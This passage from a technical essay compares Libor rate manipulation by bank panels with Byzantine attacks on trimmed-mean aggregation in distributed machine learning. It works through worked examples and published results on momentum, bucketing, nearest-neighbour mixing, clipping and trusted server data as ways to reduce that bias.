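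Some of those submissions might have matched anyway, but the emails are stronger evidence. In March 2006, a trader asked for a three-month dollar rate of 4.90% or lower. On the day, the submitter wrote that he would submit 4.90%, although 4.91% "is what I should be posting". The difference is one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point.

The trader had also written "preferably we get kicked out", meaning he wanted the submission to be low enough for the calculation to discard it. A month earlier, a colleague had asked for one high enough to be discarded. Both evidently understood that a discarded value still affects a trimmed mean.

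The first trader said the desk had about 80 billion in contracts that day. If these were three-month dollar contracts, one basis point on the published rate was worth about $2 million. When a bank lowers its submission by one basis point and the submission remains among the eight that are averaged, Libor falls by an eighth of a basis point. That would have been worth $250,000.

Barclays traders also made requests to other banks. The FSA counted at least 63 such requests, including 56 about Euribor, where the larger panel gave a single bank less influence. One trader asked traders at several panel banks for low submissions for 19 March 2007, and afterwards told one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone". He had spent months preparing for that date, when the value of many futures contracts was set.

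Barclays paid £59.5 million to the FSA, $160 million to the US Department of Justice and $200 million to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC (2012) found attempted manipulation and false reports, and the FSA found a risk that the published rates would be manipulated. Neither regulator estimated how far Barclays had moved the rates. UBS, RBS and Rabobank also settled, and Hou and Skeie report that the four banks' settlements totaled more than $3.5 billion.

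Criminal cases against individual traders have fared worse. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions because the trial judges had misdirected the juries. A bank could often borrow at a range of rates, and a submission was false only if it did not reflect the submitter's real opinion. Whether it did was for a jury to decide, even if the submitter had considered a trader's profits. The court added that a properly directed jury could have convicted one of the two, Tom Hayes, on ample evidence. In October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees, according to Associated Press' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Two days later, it quashed the conviction of a former Deutsche Bank trader, according to Harris-Davison's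 *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026).

### Seven banks on 29 June 2012

*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) shows how a single bank could move Libor, contrary to the common belief that discarding extreme submissions prevented this. Its example uses the real submissions for three-month Australian-dollar Libor on 29 June 2012, when the panel had seven banks and the calculation dropped the highest and lowest submissions. The second row shows what would have happened if the bank with the lowest submission had matched the highest.

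| | Dropped at the bottom | Dropped at the top | Averaged | Libor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real submissions | 3.90 | 4.03 | 3.99, 4.00 (twice), 4.01, 4.02 | 4.004 |
| Lowest bank submits 4.03 | 3.99 | 4.03 | 4.00 (twice), 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 | 4.012 |

The bank's own number is left out of the average in both rows. By moving from the bottom to the top, however, the bank pushes 3.99 out of the average and lets 4.03 in, which raises Libor by 0.8 basis points. This is the displacement derived earlier for training. In general, if x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the original submissions in order, one bank that moves from the bottom to the top raises the result by

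$$\frac{x_{(n-b+1)}-x_{(b+1)}}{n-2b},$$

which here is (4.03 − 3.99)/5 = 0.008 percentage points.

Withdrawing the honest low submission accounts for 0.35 of the 0.8 basis point rise, and adding the false high one accounts for the other 0.45. If the bank had submitted nothing, the calculation would have dropped the highest and lowest of the other six submissions, and Libor would have been 4.0075.

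The same false report would have raised a plain average by 1.86 basis points and the median by 1.0, from 4.00% to 4.01%. The median would have moved slightly more than the trimmed mean that day because of where the middle values happened to fall.

As in training, values beyond the cut-off add no further bias and look more suspicious, so a bank trying to manipulate the trimmed mean should go just far enough to reach the cut-off. Snider and Youle, cited by Eisl and colleagues, predicted that submissions would bunch around the cut-off points and found evidence that they did.

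### How far a few banks could have moved it

Eisl and colleagues repeated this exercise for every day from January 2005 to June 2012 on which they had usable data. They raised the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest and recalculated the rate. The table gives the average rise in basis points.

| Three-month rate | Panel in June 2012 | Banks that lie | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
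|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-dollar Libor | 7 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| | | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US-dollar Libor | 18 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor | 43 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

These figures measure only what banks could have done. The method picks the banks with the most room to raise their submissions, but a bank whose honest rate is already among the discarded high ones cannot raise Libor at all. The real submissions may already have included lies, so the starting point may not be the true rate.

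Even so, small effects could be worth a lot of money. According to Eisl and colleagues, Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point that Libor or Euribor moved.

Euribor moved least, although its submissions were more spread out, with an average range of 15.9 basis points compared with 12.4 for dollar Libor. One bank counts for less in Euribor's larger panel because the calculation averages 31 of 43 submissions, rather than eight of 16. But this helps only if the number of banks that misreport stays the same. Three banks are 19% of a 16-bank panel and 7% of a 43-bank panel, and a group with 19% of the Euribor panel would need eight banks.

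Eisl and colleagues estimate that using the median instead of the trimmed mean would cut the effect of manipulation by about a third. In the table, the reduction is about half for Euribor and a quarter when three banks manipulate dollar Libor.

With three simulated liars on the small Australian-dollar panel, the median did worst and the plain average did best. The panel had eight banks for most of the period. When the three lowest submissions move to the top, the middle two values are the two highest original submissions, so the median is close to the maximum. The plain average did better only because the simulated lies never exceeded the highest real submission, and real liars could submit higher values.

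Manipulation could also have moved Libor further when honest banks had more reason to disagree. Three banks could have moved dollar Libor by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 basis points afterwards, when the crisis had widened the range of submissions.

The same disagreement made lies hard to detect. Individual banks regularly moved in and out of the averaged group, and their submissions often went from below the published rate to above it within a day. Eisl and colleagues conclude that a particular manipulation is almost impossible to prove from the submissions alone, and investigators relied on messages instead.

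### When most of the panel submits low rates

Trimming offers little protection if most participants are wrong in the same direction. From September 2007, Barclays managers told submitters to lower their rates so that the bank would not stand out. The submitters believed that other banks' rates were already too low.

Barclays argued that its submissions could not have done much harm because they were often in the top quarter and therefore discarded. Hou and Skeie reply that a submission can be among the highest and still be below the bank's true cost of borrowing. They are right that a discarded submission can be false, but this doesn't show that it changed the trimmed mean. A false submission does that only if the honest one would have led to a different set of averaged values.

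On 29 November 2007, for example, a Barclays submitter wanted to submit 5.50% for the one-month dollar rate, 20 basis points above any other bank. Managers overruled him, and Barclays submitted 5.30%, level with the next highest. The calculation would have discarded either number as one of the highest, so this lie had no direct effect on Libor. It may still have influenced other banks, which could see the submission afterwards.

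On 17 March 2008, by contrast, Barclays cut its six-month submission by 33 basis points from the previous working day. The submission had been the highest on the panel but was now below those of five other banks, so it counted towards the average. If the bank's honest rate would still have been among the top four, the cut lowered Libor.

To estimate the combined effect of such lies, economists model how banks choose their submissions and work backwards to the true borrowing costs. *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023) does this for three-month dollar Libor from September 2007 to the end of 2010. It estimates that after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, honest reporting would have put Libor at least 25 basis points higher on average. That is more than ten times the shift Eisl and colleagues found three banks could cause during the crisis, which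 suggests that most of the panel was submitting low rates. Discarding a quarter of the values at each end cannot correct that, because the remaining values are too low as well.

One assumption behind the estimate is that no panel bank's true borrowing costs differed much from the market average over time. This is doubtful in a crisis that hit some banks harder than others. However, two other measures of what banks paid to borrow were also above Libor in this period.

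Bonaldi finds that most of the misreporting came from banks wanting to look creditworthy. Earlier models by Snider and Youle (2012) and Youle (2014) focused on trading positions, and Snider and Youle found evidence that these positions drove manipulation. Bonaldi argues that such models may have left out the main motive.

Bonaldi finds no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, even though the Barclays emails record requests from 2005 onwards. The two findings are compatible because the traders' requests went in both directions, and one submitter said he adjusted rates by only one or two basis points to meet them. Such misreporting leaves little systematic distortion for a statistical model to detect.

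### When every participant acts in its own interest

Banks can bias a trimmed mean without colluding. In *LIBOR Games*, Stenfors (2012) models a panel of four banks with the same true borrowing cost. The calculation drops the highest and lowest submissions. Each bank is equally likely to gain from a high rate, gain from a low rate or be indifferent, and it may submit the true cost or a rate that is too high or too low by an amount *a*.

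If the other three banks are honest, a lone lie has no effect because those three submit the same rate. But if the others also submit whatever suits them, a bank that submits a high rate can expect Libor to be a/3 too high. If two banks agree to submit high rates and the other two act independently, the expected error is about 0.72a. Stenfors concludes that trimming is "overwhelmingly ineffective". The model makes lying easy because it has only four banks and no punishment, but honest banks on real panels disagree with each other, which lets even a lone liar move the rate.

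Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, study groups in which everyone wants the result to be close to a personal ideal. They prove that a stable outcome exists, where no group of participants would gain by changing their reports together. Unless trimming discards everything but the median, everyone whose ideal is above this outcome reports the highest allowed value, and everyone below it reports the lowest.

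Suppose five colleagues are choosing an office temperature between 16 and 26 degrees, and their ideal temperatures are 17, 18, 25, 25 and 26. The average is 22.2.

| Rule | Reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16, 16, 26, 26, 26 | 22.0 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 16, 16, 26, 26, 26 | 22.7 |
| Median | 17, 18, 25, 25, 26 | 25.0 |

Under the first two rules, everyone exaggerates except the colleague whose ideal is already 26. Trimming one value at each end does not stop this. It also moves the result slightly further from the average ideal, because it leaves one low report and two high ones. Under the median, nobody can gain by exaggerating, but the two colleagues who prefer a cool office have no influence on how warm it gets.

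Louis and colleagues tested these three rules on groups of five in a laboratory. Participants with extreme preferences exaggerated a little less as trimming increased, but only the median made reports much more honest. As predicted, more trimming made the results more extreme and brought them closer to the median participant's ideal.

An earlier simulation, in *Combining expert judgment* (Hurley and Lior, 2002), was more favourable to trimming. A group ranked several options while some of its members voted strategically, and trimmed means compared well with other ways of combining the rankings. However, the simulation covered one specific decision, and trimming is better suited to a group with some strategic voters than to one in which everyone exaggerates.

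### What carries over to distributed learning

A trimmed mean applies the same arithmetic to banks' submissions as to one coordinate of workers' updates, so displacement, collusion and panel size affect both in the same way.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that organisations training a model together are unlikely to send false updates because they are bound by contract and face legal liability. Libor's participants were regulated banks whose names appeared beside their submissions every day, yet traders at Barclays made improper requests for more than four years. The traders had large and immediate profits to gain, however, which a hospital helping to train a diagnostic model might not. Where workers are anonymous phones, there may be nobody to fine and no office emails to search for evidence.

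Reports are difficult to check in both Libor and distributed learning. A Libor submission was an opinion, so a range of answers was defensible. A worker's gradient has a correct value, but the server cannot compute it without the worker's data.

The largest difference is that a Libor manipulator had to move only one number, and a tiny change in it on one day could be worth a lot of money. An attacker usually gains nothing from a tiny change in one coordinate of a gradient, and so has to bias many coordinates in directions that harm the model. But the attacker also has many rounds in which to do this, and each biased update changes the model from which the next round of training starts, whereas a false Libor submission did not enter the next day's calculation.

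## Which changes reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

When b = f, a full upward push raises the trimmed mean above the honest average by f/(n − 2f) times the gap between the honest average and the mean of the f lowest honest values. Keeping Byzantine workers out lowers the first factor, but that has to happen at sign-up. If the Byzantine fraction is fixed, an engineer can still make the honest reports more alike, trim at different points, replace trimming with another rule, or give the server its own data.

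### Larger batches and momentum

A worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, which adds noise to its report. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise, and therefore the part of the bias that comes from it, but requires four times as much computation.

Worker momentum achieves a similar reduction almost for free. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and reports that instead of the latest one:

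$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t .$$

In this formula, β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly past rounds lose weight in the average. It is not the trimming fraction. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging eventually reduces its variance to (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the original value. The table applies this to the trimmed mean with 20% Byzantine workers and normally distributed noise.

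| β | Remaining honest spread | Bias under a full push | Batch increase with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.42σ | none |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.10σ | 19 times |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 0.03σ | 199 times |

Byzantine workers can ignore the formula and report any values, but this doesn't help them under a full push because the server discards their values anyway.

Momentum makes each worker's report lag behind the current model. With β = 0.99, a report reflects roughly the last 100 gradients, most of which the worker computed on older versions of the model. A phone that takes part in a single round has no earlier gradients to average. Momentum also removes only noise that is new in each round. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, every worker used all its data in every round, so momentum would not change where the model settles.

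### Why a server needs to remember who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that some use of history is necessary. Their theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the reports among the workers within each round. The trimmed mean, the median and Krum are all of this kind when workers send plain gradients. For any such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

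$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\lambda},$$

where σ² is the variance of one worker's gradient and λ is the curvature. More rounds do not help, provided there are enough workers for the number of rounds.

A simplified version of the argument uses 1,000 workers and the loss (w − z)²/2, where z is a fresh data point in each round and the gradient is w − z. There are two possibilities:

- All honest data points are 0, so the best w is 0, but 200 workers are Byzantine. In each round, about 150 of them report w − 1 and the other 50 report w.
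- Everyone is honest, and each data point is 1 with probability 0.15 and otherwise 0. The best w is 0.15.

In both cases, the server receives about 150 reports of w − 1 and 850 of w. The Byzantine workers can copy the random variation in these counts, since the number of w − 1 reports would exceed 200 only about once in 100,000 rounds. A method that ignores who sent which report must behave the same in both cases, so its average error is at least 0.075 in one of them. The trimmed mean with b = 200 settles at 0, which is wrong by 0.15 if everyone is honest.

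Over many rounds, however, the workers' records differ between the two cases. If everyone is honest, each worker's average report is close to w − 0.15. If 200 are Byzantine, 800 workers report w every round and the rest average about w − 0.75. With strong momentum, the same trimmed mean is therefore nearly correct in both cases.

Averaging the aggregates over time on the server does not have this effect, because the aggregates already contain the bias.

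With worker momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls towards zero at a rate of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\Bigl(\frac1n+\alpha\Bigr)}$$

over T rounds, for workers with identically distributed data. The aggregation rule must have a squared error of at most a constant times α times the honest variance. The trimmed mean meets this condition as long as α stays clear of one half. β has to move closer to 1 as T grows, and the Byzantine workers must be the same ones throughout. If different workers can be Byzantine in each round, the limit on methods without memory applies to every algorithm. An attacker who can keep registering new identities could exploit this, so the authors suggest registering participants in advance.

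In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally helped every robust rule, including the trimmed mean. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reports the same on Fashion-MNIST with data spread evenly across workers. Under the attack by Baruch and colleagues, training with the trimmed mean diverged without momentum but not with it. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the attack's direction every other round, training converged normally, so the damage comes more from pushing the same way round after round than from the size of the push in any one round.

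Momentum is only a partial defence. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack against systems that use momentum and tested it with five Byzantine workers out of 25. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 35% even at β = 0.99. On the harder CIFAR-100, this was the only attack they tried that defeated the trimmed mean with β = 0.99.

### Mixing reports before trimming

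The server can reduce the differences between reports from workers with different data, such as one with only 7s and one with only 2s, by averaging reports in groups before it trims. Larger batches and momentum do not make these workers' reports similar.

The simplest change that reduces the bias is bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) propose in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. In each round, the server shuffles the workers, divides them into buckets of s workers, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. The expected squared distance between the averages of honest buckets is s times smaller than between honest workers. But one Byzantine worker can corrupt the average of its whole bucket, so the Byzantine fraction of the rule's inputs can be up to s times larger.

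For the trimmed mean, this is a bad trade in the worst case. There are n/s buckets, up to f of them are false, and the honest variance is about σ²/s. Putting these into the exact limit f/(n − 2f) · σ² gives roughly

$$\frac{f}{n/s-2f}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{s}=\frac{f}{n-2sf}\,\sigma^2 ,$$

which increases with s. In the running example with buckets of two, the two Byzantine workers usually spoil two of the five buckets. The server then has to trim two averages at each end, which leaves only the median. Over all possible shuffles, the average gap is about 1.4, compared with 1.0 without bucketing.

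The theorem in the bucketing paper covers Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. Their error does not shrink with the Byzantine fraction, so they have more to gain from bucketing than the trimmed mean does. In a test on handwritten digits with no attackers, where some digits were much rarer than others and workers held different digits, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. In another test, five of 25 workers copied the reports of one honest worker, which no filter can detect. Bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6%, but the plain average reached 92.7% with or without bucketing.

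*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, chooses its groups by distance:

1. For each worker, the server measures the distance from that worker's vector to every other vector.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself.
3. It applies the trimmed mean, or another robust rule, to the n mixed vectors.

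In the running example with two reports of 100, the eight nearest neighbours of any honest report are the eight honest reports. All honest workers therefore get a mixed value of 4.5, and the trimmed mean is also 4.5, which removes the gap of 1.0. But if the Byzantine workers report 8.9, the honest workers at 6, 7 and 8 include both false values in their averages and leave out 1 and 2. The mixed values are then 4.5 four times, 5.49 once and 6.35 five times, and trimming two at each end gives 5.59. The gap is now 1.09, slightly more than the 1.0 without mixing.

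The published guarantee is that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

With mixing, the published κ for the median with 1% Byzantine workers falls from about 4.1 to 0.41. For the trimmed mean in the running example, the same formula raises the published κ from 2.67 to 7.33 and the exact κ from 0.33 to 2.67. A better proof could lower these figures, but not below 0.33, because no aggregation rule, including mixing followed by trimming, can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 here.

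Yet mixing helps the trimmed mean considerably in practice. Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during 800 rounds, in per cent. Plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent without an attack.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Bucketing first | Mixing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate false values | 76.2 | 55.9 | 79.0 |
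| Honest average, reversed and rescaled | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.9 |
| False labels | 36.9 | 70.2 | 94.8 |
| Reversed signs | 27.5 | 51.0 | 84.8 |
| Copies of one honest worker | 89.8 | 94.4 | 96.0 |

Bucketing made the first two attacks more harmful. With 17 workers in buckets of two, there are nine buckets, and trimming four at each end leaves only the median. On CIFAR-10, two Byzantine workers sending moderate false values kept the accuracy of the trimmed mean with bucketing at about 10%, no better than guessing.

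Allouah and colleagues suspect that analyzing average rather than worst-case data would explain the gains from mixing, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the vectors have d coordinates, where d is very large, and the honest noise is independent and normal in each. Two honest vectors are then about √2 · σ√d apart, while a false vector that is zσ above the honest average in every coordinate is about √(1 + z²) · σ√d from each honest one. If z is greater than 1, the honest vectors are closer to each other than to the false one, so their mixes leave it out. The attackers must therefore keep z just below 1. With 20% Byzantine workers, false vectors then make up a quarter of each mix and shift it by about 0.25σ, compared with 0.42σ for a full push against the trimmed mean alone. Attackers don't face this limit when there is only one coordinate, as in the running example.

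Mixing also preserves rare data. In the earlier example of ten workers with one digit each, the trimmed mean with b = 1 discarded the only nonzero gradient, −0.9, from the worker with the 7s. If the server mixes first, every mix that includes this worker has the value −0.9/9 = −0.1, close to the true average of −0.09. Trimming afterward keeps this worker's contribution unless the worker is the farthest from most of the others.

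The computation needed for mixing grows with the square of the number of workers, since the server has to compare every pair. With 1,000 workers, it takes about 100 times as much work as sorting each coordinate. Mixing also stops helping when workers differ too much, because false reports then become some honest workers' nearest neighbours. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* tested mixing on MNIST with 30% Byzantine workers sending very large updates. Mixing improved the trimmed mean when up to 60% of the data was sorted by digit, but failed when more than 80% was.

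A model with enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data would remove the bias at the optimum, because all honest gradients would be zero there and would no longer disagree. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum, provided that honest gradients differ by at most a small multiple of their average during training (G = 0 and a small B² in the earlier notation). However, a larger model takes more compute to train and more bandwidth to send, which may make it impractical for a system that runs on phones.

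### Moving the cut

Taking the median instead of the trimmed mean lowers the worst-case bias for normal data, as calculated earlier. But the median discards the tails even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values of at least 1 with density 3/x⁴, which have a mean of 1.5 but a median of 1.26, however many workers there are. A trimmed mean that cuts 10% at each end gives 1.34. In one of their tests, each worker computed gradients from a single image, and each digit was half as common as the one before. Training with the median reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits.

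When attackers push the mean upward, symmetric trimming removes too many low values, so the server could trim more from the top than from the bottom. The next table shows the results for the running example, where the correct answer is 4.5.

| Cut at the bottom | Cut at the top | Both report 100 | Both report −100 | Both report 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
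| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 | −22.4 | 3.75 |

Trimming the two lowest values and the four highest removes the upward bias but doubles the downward bias, from 1.0 to 2.0. It also makes the result 0.5 too low when the Byzantine workers do nothing harmful. An attacker who knows the rule will push down. Choosing at random in each round which side to trim more heavily does not help either, because an upward push then gives 4.5 half of the time and 6.5 the other half. The average is 5.5, the same as with symmetric trimming, but with more noise.

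Trimming more from one end than the other makes sense only if the server can predict which way the attackers will push the mean. This might be possible in a market where every participant profits from a high price. In training, however, the attacker can choose a different direction for each of millions of coordinates, and the server would have to predict them all. It cannot safely infer the direction from the reports, because a long upper tail may come from honest workers with rare data.

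Rules that keep the values nearest to a centre, such as mean around median and Phocas, let the reported values determine how many are cut from each end. The first comparison of rules showed that this can remove the error caused by false reports far from the centre, but modest false reports can then do more harm than under symmetric trimming.

### Clipping, and the case against it

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed along with worker momentum, discards nothing. The server starts from a centre v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and shortens each report's difference from v to a length of at most τ, the clipping radius. It then adds the average of these differences to the centre:

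$$v_{\text{new}} = v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Bigr).$$

Clipping keeps each of the n workers' reports within a distance τ of the current centre, so a false report can move the centre by at most τ/n per step. An unusual honest worker still has some influence. Computation grows in proportion to n. A single clipping step also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the reports, whereas trimming requires the individual values for sorting.

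Suppose the centre in the running example is 4.5 and the clipping radius is τ = 2. The clipped honest differences cancel, and each report of 100 counts as +2, so the new centre is 4.5 + 4/10 = 4.9. The gap after one round is 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the trimmed mean. If the honest workers keep sending the same values, however, the centre rises to 5.14 in the next round and eventually settles at 5.5, the same value as the trimmed mean. Any radius from 1 to 3.5 gives this result. A larger radius increases the bias, and with τ = 5 the centre settles at 5.75. A smaller radius makes the centre slow to follow real changes in the gradient.

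In July 2026, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* set out this objection in general form. Clipping limits how far a false report can pull but never stops it from pulling, so the result is biased whenever honest workers disagree and the false reports do not cancel. The paper derives the size of the bias for a particular choice of radius. If all false reports pull in the same direction, and the honest reports are not too scattered, the squared error is

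$$\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\cdot\sigma^2 .$$

This equals the trimmed mean's exact worst case, f/(n − 2f) · σ², but clipping with this radius also reaches it on ordinary data. In the running example, the radius is 5.29 and the centre settles at 5.82, 1.32 too high.

The paper's alternative, the truncated-quadratic rule, ignores any report farther than τ from the centre and otherwise works like clipping. The server estimates the radius from the median report and the other reports' typical distance from it. In the running example, a server that starts at the median, 5.5, gets a radius of 5. The next table compares the results for three false values.

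| Rule | Both report 8.9 | Both report 10.4 | Both report 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 5.59 | 5.44 | 4.5 |
| Clipping with τ = 2, once settled | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Truncated-quadratic, once settled | 5.38 | 5.68 | 4.5 |

The truncated-quadratic rule eliminates the bias from distant lies but gives full weight to any lie within the radius, so the most harmful false values are just inside it. The proof does not show an advantage over clipping, since the paper derives the same coefficient for both rules,

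$$\kappa=\frac{4\alpha}{1-2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}} .$$

For 20% Byzantine workers this is 4, compared with the trimmed mean's exact value of 0.33.

The case for the new rule therefore rests on experiments. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with four Byzantine workers out of 25 and 40% of the data sorted by class. All workers used momentum. The figures for clipping come from an equivalent rule based on the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones.

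| Attack | Trimmed mean | Clipping | Truncated-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.5 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Moderate false values | 66.7 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| Copies of one honest worker | 67.0 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| False labels | 65.6 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Reversed signs | 62.0 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Rescaled honest average | 46.8 | 42.2 | 68.2 |

In the last row, the false updates were almost 16 times as long as the honest average. The new rule gained most there, as expected, since it ignores distant reports. Clipping did slightly better against moderate false values. Clipping had looked so good before because the bucketing paper used a weaker version of the last attack, with false updates only a tenth as long as the honest average, which even plain averaging can withstand.

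The new rule was also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of f. When the server assumed that nearly half of the workers were Byzantine, the new rule's accuracy hardly changed, while the trimmed mean did poorly against some attacks. These results come from the rule's designers, though, and none of the six attacks targeted the edge of the rule's radius.

Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack on clipping that exploits its predictable centre. The centre is the previous aggregate, which every worker can work out from the change in the model. On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread data, the attack cut accuracy by nearly 35% at β = 0.99, the setting recommended for clipping. On CIFAR-100 it cut accuracy by 40%. They propose clipping small groups of workers one after another, with a new centre each time, so that attackers cannot predict it. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the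 level without an attack.

### Data of the server's own

All these methods rely only on the workers' reports, and as the earlier example with workers at −1 and 0 showed, the same reports can have an innocent or a malicious explanation. A server with trustworthy data can sometimes tell which is correct. In FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021), the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset. It weights each worker's update by how closely its direction matches the server's, gives no weight to updates that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the length of the server's update. In 2025 tests by Kritharakis and colleagues, a rule with trusted data did better than the trimmed mean, which suggests that such data is valuable even when attackers are in the majority.

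Özfatura and colleagues object that privacy concerns may rule out giving the server a trusted dataset in most federated systems. People's data stay on their phones so that the server does not have to collect them. The operator could use public data or pay volunteers, but their data may differ from everyone else's. If the trusted set contains no 7s, the worker with all the 7s may look suspicious, and the server would again discard rare data. The objection does not apply when the server already holds the full training set and distributes it only to share the computation, as with rented cloud machines or volunteers' computers.

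A small trusted dataset is also too noisy to reveal a small bias. With 20% Byzantine workers and similar data on every worker, the trimmed mean's bias is 0.42 times the random error of one worker's gradient. To make its own gradient that accurate, the server would need between five and six times as much data as a worker uses. With less data, the server can still detect an update that points the wrong way, but it might not be able to distinguish a shift of a fraction of σ in each coordinate from random variation between gradients.
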